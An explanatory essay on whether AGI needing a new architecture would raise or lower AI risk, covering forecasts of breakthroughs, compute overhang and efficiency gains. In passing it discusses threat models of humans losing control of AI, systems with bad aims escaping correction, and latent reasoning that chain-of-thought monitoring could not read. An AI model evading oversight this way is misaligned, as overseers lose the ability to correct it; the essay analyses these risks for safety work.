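# Whether a Shift to New AI Architectures Would Raise or Lower the Risk from AI

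## The sceptics' argument, the two replies and the terms they need

Nearly all leading AI systems today are language models. Developers first train such a system to predict human text and other data, then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Researchers disagree about whether language models can become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work without human direction. This matters for safety because the worst outcomes people fear from AI, such as humans permanently losing control of it, mostly involve an agent about that capable. If language models can never become such agents, the danger would have to come from a different kind of AI, which nobody has built yet.

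Some people take this as a reason to worry less about AI. Others expect a switch to a new kind of AI to make matters worse, because it could come suddenly and leave everyone with the wrong safety methods. Still others hope the new kind would be easier to understand and control.

### The argument that danger can wait

Written out in steps, the relaxed view runs roughly like this:

1. Today's way of building AI will not produce dangerous general agents, however much data and computing power developers add.
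2. So a dangerous general agent would need a breakthrough to a different kind of AI.
3. Breakthroughs of that size take a long time to arrive.
4. So the danger is distant, and work on it can wait.

Sceptics often leave out the claim that breakthroughs take a long time, although their conclusion depends on it. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives a fairly complete version of the argument. It reports researchers' doubts about the current approach, judges the prospect of general intelligence "remote", and concludes that there is "still plenty of time" to work out how to give a superintelligent system safe values. It also supports continued research on misbehaviour in current models. Part of its case is now out of date, namely that the AI agents of mid-2025 were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. In November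 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at the developer Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Sceptics doubt language models for different reasons, which point to different replacements. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, wrote with Jacob Browning in 2023 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". He wants AI with a world model, which he defines as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (interview quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would return to symbolic methods, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit statements. *An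 Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) stresses efficiency: people generalise from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data, perhaps because they store a huge collection of special cases, whereas a brain forms compact abstractions. The philosopher Shannon Vallor holds that general intelligence requires sentience, which she thinks language models lack. An agent that feels nothing could still do harm, so her reason, whatever its merits, does little to support the sceptics' argument.

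Some critics would keep the language model as a component. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes a field split between believers in scaling and advocates of world models, and instead proposes adding a coordinating layer on top of existing models. More data may not settle such disputes quickly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come and how risky it is.

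### What the AAAI survey supports

The figure sceptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of the field, and 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield general intelligence.

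That is a large majority, but the sample leans away from the companies that build the largest models. Two thirds of the respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. AAAI also let people choose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, and 31% took those on robots and other embodied AI. If the questions on general intelligence worked the same way, the 76% is based on fewer than 475 answers. The respondents also did not all draw the relaxed conclusion. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, yet 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop.

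The answers also date from spring 2025 or earlier. By December 2026, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem. Their abilities on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, were still growing exponentially. They were weaker on tasks where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

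The wording of the survey question matters more than its date, though. The question was about scaling up current approaches, so whether a "no" implies a need for a breakthrough depends on what counts as a current approach. That in turn depends on how developers build and train a language model.

### How developers build and train a language model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its architecture is the set of parts it has and the way information passes between them. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, an architecture from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's numbers with information from the tokens before it, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. A small network then processes each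 token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. Because attention compares each token with all earlier ones, the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length.

The abilities come from training, which starts with pretraining on a very large body of data. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm repeatedly nudges the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another) so as to lower the pretraining loss:

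$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The loss would be zero for a model that always assigned the actual token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 for one that always assigned it a probability of one half.

Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score called a reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. RL works best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), notes that these later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute, the amount of calculation used. After training,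 developers freeze the parameters and release the model. When someone uses the model, it usually writes out intermediate reasoning in words, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

Here, a paradigm means an architecture together with the training that gives the system its abilities. The two can change separately. Around 2024, for example, developers began using RL heavily to improve their models' chains of thought, which changed the training considerably but not the transformer architecture.

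These terms make the survey result look less decisive. Genewein and colleagues come close to the sceptics' opening premise when they report a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. The missing ingredients they list include longer working memory, learning that continues in use, and training in interactive environments. They call these evolutions of the current paradigm, because many researchers already work on them with the biggest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or training procedures, which they consider nearly impossible to predict. A researcher can therefore agree with the 76% about scaling and still expect AGI without any breakthrough. The survey is decent evidence that experts in early 2025 thought scaling current methods would not produce AGI, though it is weak evidence that AGI requires a different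 kind of AI.

### Four changes that "a new architecture" may mean

Arguments about new architectures often run together four changes that have little to do with one another technically.

- New layers, same training. Developers alter the wiring and still train the model on human data in the usual way. Mamba and S4, for example, are designs whose work grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so they can take in much longer documents.
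- Reasoning outside words. The system does its intermediate reasoning in internal numbers and never writes it down. Researchers call this latent reasoning.
- Learning after release. The parameters stay adjustable, and the system picks up skills from its own experience. The known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where new learning wipes out old.
- Abilities from reward and planning. The system gets most of its competence from trial and error, or from planning with a world model, and little from human text. Today's models have moved some way in this direction already, but they start from pretraining on what people wrote.

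The following four examples combine these changes in different ways. A hybrid model alternates transformer layers with recurrent layers, which read the text in order and keep a fixed-size running summary. A text-diffusion model starts with a passage of blanked-out or scrambled tokens and restores the whole passage over several steps, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. A looped transformer sends its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Brain-like AGI is AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's name for a future system that would learn by reinforcement and planning, as he thinks brains do, rather than by imitating text.

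| System | New wiring | Reasoning outside words | Learning after release | Abilities from reward and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of transformer and recurrent layers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Text-diffusion model | Slight | In part | No | No |
| Looped transformer | Yes | In part | No | No |
| Brain-like AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries marked "in part" are judgment calls. A looped transformer can still write a chain of thought, but each extra pass lets it do more computation between one written word and the next. A text-diffusion model can keep the transformer's layers almost unchanged, but its prediction task is different, and its half-finished drafts may not form a readable line of reasoning.

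Real products may make several of these changes together. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that the company is working on successors to the transformer that reason in internal numbers and learn from experience. This is the company's description of its own aims, and is little evidence of how well the models work. But such models would combine new wiring, latent reasoning and learning after release, so asking whether this kind of "post-transformer AI" is safer involves at least three separate questions.

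### The pessimist and the optimist reply

Pessimists can grant that language models will never be AGI. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers AI risk, does so for the sake of argument but disputes that AGI is therefore far off. The transformer is only nine years old, and something equally important could be invented within a few years. The new method would not have to wait for hardware, because companies have already built enormous data centres for language models (this is called compute overhang). Other pessimists worry that people would be unprepared. Much current safety work studies language models, in some cases by reading their chains of thought, and lawmakers have written rules with the same systems in mind. If the dangerous system reasons outside words or learns after release, some of this research and regulation may not apply to it, and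 people could have little time to replace it. On this view, if the sceptics are right about language models, the situation is more dangerous than the one they dismiss.

Optimists think the replacement could be safer. A language model's aims emerge from training, and researchers have to infer them afterwards. A different design might have an explicit objective and plan towards it within fixed limits, as LeCun proposes, or do part of its reasoning in formal logic, where a computer can check each step. The AAAI report lends this some support. Its chapter on reasoning finds "considerable promise" in combining machine learning with formal reasoning, notably for safety and transparency. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. If they are right, the first AGI would contain large parts that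 people can inspect. But they are a self-selected group forecasting systems nobody has built, and a system can have checkable parts while its learned parts make the decisions.

### Three comparisons behind "more risk" and "less risk"

The two replies do not contradict each other, because pessimists mostly discuss how the new AI would arrive, while optimists mostly discuss what it would be like after it arrived. Whether a new architecture would raise or lower the risk is therefore two questions, one about the AI's arrival and one about the AI itself. Both use the same baseline, a world in which language models themselves grow into AGI.

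One comparison, the subject of the sceptics' argument, is about timing, meaning whether dangerous AI arrives earlier or later than it would have without the shift. Another is about the transition, meaning how abruptly abilities rise and how well safety methods, institutions and laws fit the new system. Extra years help here only if people spend them on work that carries over to that system. The last is about safety at equal capability, meaning which of two systems that can do the same things is more likely to have bad aims or to escape correction. This comparison must hold capability fixed, because early versions of a new design may look harmless only because they cannot do much yet.

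A paradigm can do well on one comparison and badly on another. Suppose that next year somebody invents a planner with readable goals that runs well on existing data centres. Dangerous capability would then come early and abruptly, but the planner would be safer than a language model of the same ability. Brain-like AGI might be decades away, yet worse on abruptness and safety if it went from unimpressive to superhuman quickly, as Byrnes expects, and had learned its aims from reward alone. A hybrid of transformer and recurrent layers would probably change little except the computation needed to process long documents.

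A delay alone does not show that the risk is lower, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 is the chance that dangerous AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe by then if it exists. Suppose these are 60% and 10% if language models are enough to reach AGI, which gives a risk of 6%. If AGI needs a new paradigm, the first chance might fall to 30%, but a rushed transition might double the second to 20%, so the risk would still be 6%. If the breakthrough then came in 2045, people would face the 20% chance of catastrophe at that time.

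## Whether needing a breakthrough puts the danger far off

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried in 2026 to estimate how long a breakthrough would take. He treats the history of AI as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off from language models. AGI would very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one. It would probably also use deep learning, which trains networks with many layers and seems a reasonable way to imitate how the brain learns. On Alexander's reading, LeCun would keep deep learning and replace the language model, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. The missing breakthrough would then be about as big as the invention of the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

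### Lindy's law and the next advance

To guess when an advance of that size might come, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted $t$ years will probably last about $t$ more. Here it applies to the stretch of time since the last such advance. If that stretch is $t$ years so far, the chance of waiting more than $s$ further years is

$$P(\text{wait} > s) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

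The chance that the advance takes more than $s$ years is one half when $s = t$, so the median wait is $t$. The chance is three quarters when $s = t/3$, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes within $t/3$ years. The transformer is nine years old, so the formula gives an even chance of something equally important within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He points out that three to five years is roughly how soon people who believe in language models expect AGI.

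The formula also gives the sceptics some support, because it puts the chance of waiting more than $3t$ years at 25%. That is more than 27 years for the next breakthrough comparable to the transformer, and more than 48 for one comparable to deep learning.

Alexander applies the law without defending it. The usual defence supposes that the gap between two advances lasts $T$ years and that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. If $t$ years have passed so far, the share of the gap that has passed, $t/T$, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining wait exceeds $s$ years only if $T$ is greater than $t+s$. This happens when the share is below $t/(t+s)$, which has probability $t/(t+s)$. The same formula follows if advances arrive at random at some constant rate, every rate seems equally likely beforehand, and $t$ years then pass without an advance.

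Both derivations assume a person who knows only how long it has been. Someone who knows more about the field, such as how close the current candidates are to working, should adjust the formula's estimate up or down accordingly.

The answer also depends heavily on which advance is the right yardstick. Applied to the other entries on Alexander's list, the formula gives very different waits:

| Last comparable advance | Years since (to 2026) | 25% chance within | Even chance within | 25% chance of waiting more than |
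|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

A sceptic who thinks neural networks themselves were a wrong turn should use the bottom row, or an even earlier point, and will get a distant date. LeCun's position belongs in the transformer row, or at most the row below it.

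Which advances belong on the list is also a matter of taste. Someone who applied the law in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected the next advance by about 1985. On Alexander's list it came in 2010, and the formula gives only a 21% chance of a wait that long. But his list leaves out backpropagation, the method for training layered networks that caught on in 1986. If it is included, the 1976 forecast was off by only one year.

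A bigger weakness is that Alexander allows for only one more advance. AGI might need two of that size, such as a new way of learning and a new way of planning. If advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of getting at least two within $s$ years is $\left(\frac{s}{t+s}\right)^2$. For advances as big as the transformer, the median wait is then about 22 years instead of nine, and the chance reaches 25% after nine years instead of three. Even so, a one-in-four chance by 2035 is too high to put the subject aside.

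### Harder ideas, more researchers and candidates on the shelf

Researchers may have found the easy ideas already, in which case the next paradigm would take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers over time, which usually keeps the interval between advances about constant. He would be right in a simple model where each advance takes $d$ times as much research as the one before, and the research done per year grows exponentially at rate $g$. Advances then arrive about every $(\ln d)/g$ years. If each advance takes four times as much research as the last and research grows 15% a year, that is about one advance a decade. If research stopped growing, each wait would be four times as long as the previous one.

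Alexander thinks Lindy's law, if anything, puts the next breakthrough too far off, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI systems are about to add to it. He gives no figures for this. The number of researchers also matters less than how much research goes into alternatives to language models, and he says the leading laboratories will not risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. This weakens his argument, because the field can grow enormously while most of its new researchers work on the existing method.

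His partial answer is that the laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms. If scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried these out, after which progress would resume from where language models had stopped, at about the old rate. In that case, needing a new paradigm would cause little delay, and the best forecast would extend the current trend.

This is plausible for some of the changes that people call new architectures. Hybrids, text-diffusion models and looped transformers already exist, and a company that needed one could adopt it quickly. But they all still learn mainly from human data, which some sceptics think is the problem. Far fewer ideas seem ready to use for a system that learns as the brain does. Byrnes (2025) notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that there are dozens of theories about what the layers of the human cortex compute, but they contradict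 one another, and the simulations built on them are toy models with no practical use. Alexander's own list also includes a gap of 43 years, so "a few months" describes how fast companies can adopt an idea that works but is little guide to how long it takes to find one.

Without using Lindy's law, Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm will arrive "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, so roughly 2030 to 2050, though he adds that nobody really knows. To people who think this is too soon, he points out that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though companies first had to build huge data centres and train many experts. The next paradigm could use the data centres and experts that already exist. He also answers people who expect it sooner, saying that important ideas can take decades to find and that what he has seen of current research makes him doubt anyone will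 get there in under five years.

Lindy's law gives a less certain forecast for a transformer-sized advance, with about a 31% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030, 42% that it arrives in the two decades after that, and 27% that it arrives later. Byrnes's range is narrower because he relies on his own judgment of the research, which is worth something but is hard for outsiders to check. Under either estimate, a sceptic can reasonably think the breakthrough is more than ten years away, but being confident of that requires a further argument, such as that AGI needs several separate advances.

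### Whether AI will find the next paradigm

These estimates mostly rest on the pace of human research, which would be a poor guide if AI systems were searching for the new architecture. A language model could fall well short of AGI, as the sceptics think, and still be good enough at research to find a design that achieves it.

Byrnes expected language models to help only the way Google or a good programming library does. He added that he did not much care who made the discovery, since his concern is the world after it. But who makes the discovery matters a great deal for timing.

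His essay also contains an example that is now out of date. Some people argue that if a far more powerful kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it by now, given how much money is at stake. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits to be made, but he lists a few ideas that people could have had much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which carried a million-dollar prize and was still unsolved in 2025. Byrnes saw no reason to assume that the proof must be complicated, since many proofs look simple once someone has found them.

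On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, passed his checks the next day, including one by a second, independently written checker. So the proof is correct, but it is a poor example of a simple idea that stayed hidden. Written out, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and one number theorist said it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A shorter version followed within days, and a simple proof may yet turn up, but for now the suitcase supports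 Byrnes's point better than the Riemann hypothesis does.

The proof counts more against his view that language models are mere tools. Alpöge guided the search over several months, moving from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Search engines do not make suggestions of that kind. Expert guidance is also not always necessary, since Torres records that OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results the month before, most of them from a single prompt.

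How far this carries over to AI research is open to dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for decades, thinks the methods should extend to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him on this, and also quotes his remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035. This is only one case, and it is memorable because it was a surprise, but it should make people less confident in any forecast that puts a breakthrough ten years away.

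Mathematics, however, is unusually well suited to AI. The Riemann hypothesis was a precise statement, and Lean could confirm a proof in a day or so. Nobody can say in advance what a new AI paradigm has to look like. Testing a candidate requires training it, which may be very expensive, and a promising design may do worse than language models for years before it does better. Researchers have to judge which weak early results deserve more work, and METR found that AI systems still fell short in this kind of judgment when it asked them to design new tests.

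A computer can check some scores in AI research, such as pretraining loss. In a post of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that we could "conceivably" see an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027, similar to the recent one in mathematics. The quotations are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

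Some evidence supports Pachocki. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and its coding agent Codex has contributed to insights about pretraining, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Still, Pachocki says "conceivably", so he is describing only a possibility.

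He is also describing better pretraining, which need not mean a different kind of AI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. Many rapid advances in pretraining could well include a successor to the transformer, because an architecture that predicts text better would have a lower loss, the measure of prediction error. They would be much less likely to include brain-like AGI, because a system that learns from reward and planning, and never practises predicting text, might score terribly on this measure even if it were the better route to AGI. Automated research makes the most progress where there is a score to improve, and the scores that AI companies have today mostly suit language models.

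The two events therefore make new architectures for language models more likely to come soon. They also make a different paradigm somewhat more likely to come soon, since AI can speed up the mathematics and programming that any such project needs. They do not show that AI can recognise a promising paradigm before it has produced good scores.

### What extra years would buy

Suppose the sceptics are right about timing as well, and AGI is 25 years away. Byrnes thinks this would still call for urgent planning, just as people plan that far ahead for climate change, infrastructure and retirement. Other things being equal, he would like AGI to come later, because researchers are making progress on alignment (giving an AI the aims its developers intend) but are nowhere near ready. Extra years would also give governments time to set up competent regulators and the public time to decide what it wants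 from such systems.

How much a delay helps depends on what people do with the time. Useful preparation can be roughly measured as the length of the delay multiplied by the share of the work that still applies when the new AI arrives. Ten years of research gives two years of useful preparation if a fifth of it carries over, while three years gives 2.7 if nine tenths does. So even if the sceptics are right that AGI is further off than most people in the field believe, the world could be less prepared for it than if language models had reached it sooner.

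Byrnes fears something like this. By his estimate, more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. As a check, he opened the Alignment Forum, a website for this research, and had to scroll through 20 posts before he found one that did not depend on that assumption. Neither the estimate nor the check is a survey, and people who hold the assumption may also do work that doesn't depend on it. Secure facilities for testing dangerous software, for instance, would be useful with any architecture. And if developers combine an early version of the new method with language models, as a reader argues in a comment under Byrnes's essay, more of the existing work would apply.

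Byrnes expects the new paradigm to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so he wants researchers to work out alignment and test procedures while it still seems irrelevant. Some of this work is possible even before anyone has built the system. If it will learn as brains do, researchers can study brains now, as Byrnes does. But a sceptic who expects a different successor would have to prepare for that one instead, and the more candidates there are, the less effort researchers can put into each.

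## How a more efficient method meets computers that already exist

How suddenly a breakthrough raises AI's abilities depends partly on the compute overhang, the stock of existing computers that a better method could use immediately. A company that wants a hundred times more compute for its language models normally has to spend years buying chips and building power supplies. A method that needed a hundredth of the compute could give the company the same benefit from the data centres it already owns.

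People also use the phrase for two situations that could make AI more dangerous but could happen with current language models, without a new method. First, if governments stopped large training runs for some years while chip factories kept working, cheap chips would pile up, and the first runs after the pause could be far bigger than the last ones before it. Second, training a model takes much more compute than running it, so the computers that trained a model can then run a great many copies of it at once.

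### Turning a gain in efficiency into years of progress

Researchers express the advantage of a new method as its compute-equivalent gain. Suppose the old method, trained with compute $C$, reaches a pretraining loss of $L_{\text{old}}(C)$. The gain is the number $f(C)$ for which

$$L_{\text{new}}\!\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = L_{\text{old}}(C)$$

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) treats the efficiency gain from a new method as a function of training compute, $f(C)$, because a method may save little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. If $f(C)$ is 10, the new method gets the same result with a tenth of the compute. Earlier studies mostly treated the gain as a single number.

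By one estimate, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that adopted a method with a constant efficiency gain $f$, and kept its budget the same, would gain the equivalent of $\ln f / \ln 4.1$ years of compute growth. A 77-fold gain would be worth about three years, and a 1,000-fold gain about five.

This exaggerates the jump, because developers also improve their existing methods while their budgets grow. According to an estimate by Ho and colleagues that Gundlach and colleagues report, such improvements cut the compute needed for a given result 2.83-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Ordinary progress was then worth $4.1 \times 2.83 \approx 11.6$-fold a year, and each gain corresponds to less time:

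| One-off gain | Years of budget growth alone | Years of budget growth and better methods together |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 77-fold | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 2.8 |

By one published estimate, the shift to models that reason in a chain of thought brought a ten-fold gain, although those models cost more to run. So the field has already had a one-off gain worth about a year of progress without changing architecture.

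Compute-equivalent gains suit the less radical case, in which a new architecture does the same job as the transformer with less calculation. If language models level off below AGI, as in the case the sceptics describe, no amount of compute would let them match a method that reaches it, so $f(C)$ is undefined. The useful comparison is then between the compute the new method needs and the compute that exists. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would need very little compute.

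### The switch from LSTMs to transformers

The last change of architecture gives some idea of how large such a gain can be. Before the transformer, most leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are built from recurrent layers. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of both kinds on the same web text. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million, tiny by today's standards. They searched for good training settings for each architecture and recorded the lowest loss it reached with each amount of compute.

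Some of the loss is unavoidable, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers estimated this part at 1.9 and studied the rest. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extending both trends to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold.

The gap widens because the two architectures improve at different rates. In the fitted trends, the remaining loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $C^{-0.093}$ for transformers. Setting the two losses equal gives

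$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

The other changes tested, such as different optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the parameters) and different ways of telling the model where each token stands in the text, improved efficiency much less. Most saved less than half the compute, and together they improved efficiency less than tenfold, by about the same factor at every scale tested. Gains also overlap, so combining changes helps less than multiplying their separate gains would suggest. At one small scale, the separate gains, including the one from dropping LSTMs, multiply to 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

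A separate experiment found similarly modest gains from changes to models since the transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public training data from each of those years. In runs of $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of changes to the models gave a 3.7-fold gain, while better data gave a 12-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new architecture that still learned from text could probably use today's better data straight away. A system that learned mainly from its own experience would lose much of that benefit.

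The 77-fold figure comes from a comparison with a modern transformer, which includes refinements made after 2017, so the original design would have had a smaller lead. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Still, two other estimates cited in the paper, for budgets of about that size, are 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold, so a gain of tens of times in 2017 is fairly well supported.

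The figures for later years are much rougher. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extend their trends to runs with tens of thousands of times more compute than their experiments used. They estimate that by then the efficiency gain was 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with an early transformer, and 3,360-fold from all the changes they count. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, that total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

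### Why scaling up can surprise people

A researcher who compared the two architectures only in the smallest of these runs would have seen an eightfold saving and missed most of the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new method might even do worse than the old one in small models and better in large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a version of the attention step that needs less memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which were not short of memory, so its benefits were not obvious, but it became crucial once models grew.

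The jump can also be larger than the saving. The gain $f(C)$ is the factor by which a developer could cut the compute needed to match its existing model, but a developer with a big data centre would rather spend its whole budget on a better model. If the gain is 77 at the present budget and grows as $C^{0.28}$, then spending the full budget on the new method gives what the old method would give with $77^{1/0.72}$, or roughly 400, times as much compute. That is equivalent to more than four years of budget growth, instead of three for a gain of 77. The figure of 400 means little because it stretches an already long extrapolation, but if the gain grows with scale, a developer that spends its whole budget benefits more than the saving suggests.

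Training budgets in 2017 were small by today's standards, and much of the transformer's advantage appeared only as budgets grew. A comparable method invented now could run on today's data centres within months. The transformer's history is the best evidence for the pessimists' worry about compute overhang, though it is only one change of architecture.

The owners of large computers would gain most from a more efficient method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a group that can use only $10^{16}$ FLOP, better methods may have brought as little as a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law (the regular doubling of what a chip can do) would give in ten years. For developers near the frontier, efficiency improved by a factor of thousands.

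Gains of this kind slow down once a developer has moved the new method onto its biggest computers. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with an invented technique that gives a 1.1-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP and a 4-fold gain at $10^{25}$. Someone who measures the technique after budgets have grown will report the 4-fold gain, but a developer whose compute stayed at the lower level would only ever get the 1.1-fold gain. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small, given how companies probably measure their progress. Even so, part of the past rate of improvement depended on a growing supply of chips, so the rate would fall if that supply stopped growing.

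Learning to scale a new architecture also takes time. In 2020 researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. It recommended too little data, and a corrected rule followed in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at 2023 budgets, the correction made training about 3.7 times more compute-efficient for developers who had followed the old rule. The first large runs of a new architecture would probably waste compute in similar ways, which would spread the jump over several rounds of training.

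### The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

Unused compute may have had this effect more recently, without any new architecture. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same held-out text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these data, which meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 in nine months of 2026, compared with 0.07 in the three years before. A fall of 0.12 means the model gives about 12% more probability, on average, to the token that actually comes next (a geometric average, since the loss is a logarithm).

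Steady growth in compute would not normally produce this bend. In trends like those Gundlach and colleagues fitted, multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, so each fall is smaller than the last. Either something else changed or the measurements are misleading.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation based on public information. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied ordinary improvements that human researchers had made in the meantime, and scaled up quickly because it already had the compute. gw presents this as the explanation that any alternative must improve on, without claiming to know that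 it is true, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis.

The older data fit this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer published in December in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also supports the account. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the acceleration is less clear, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The same article gives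 METR's range for the acceleration at OpenAI as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

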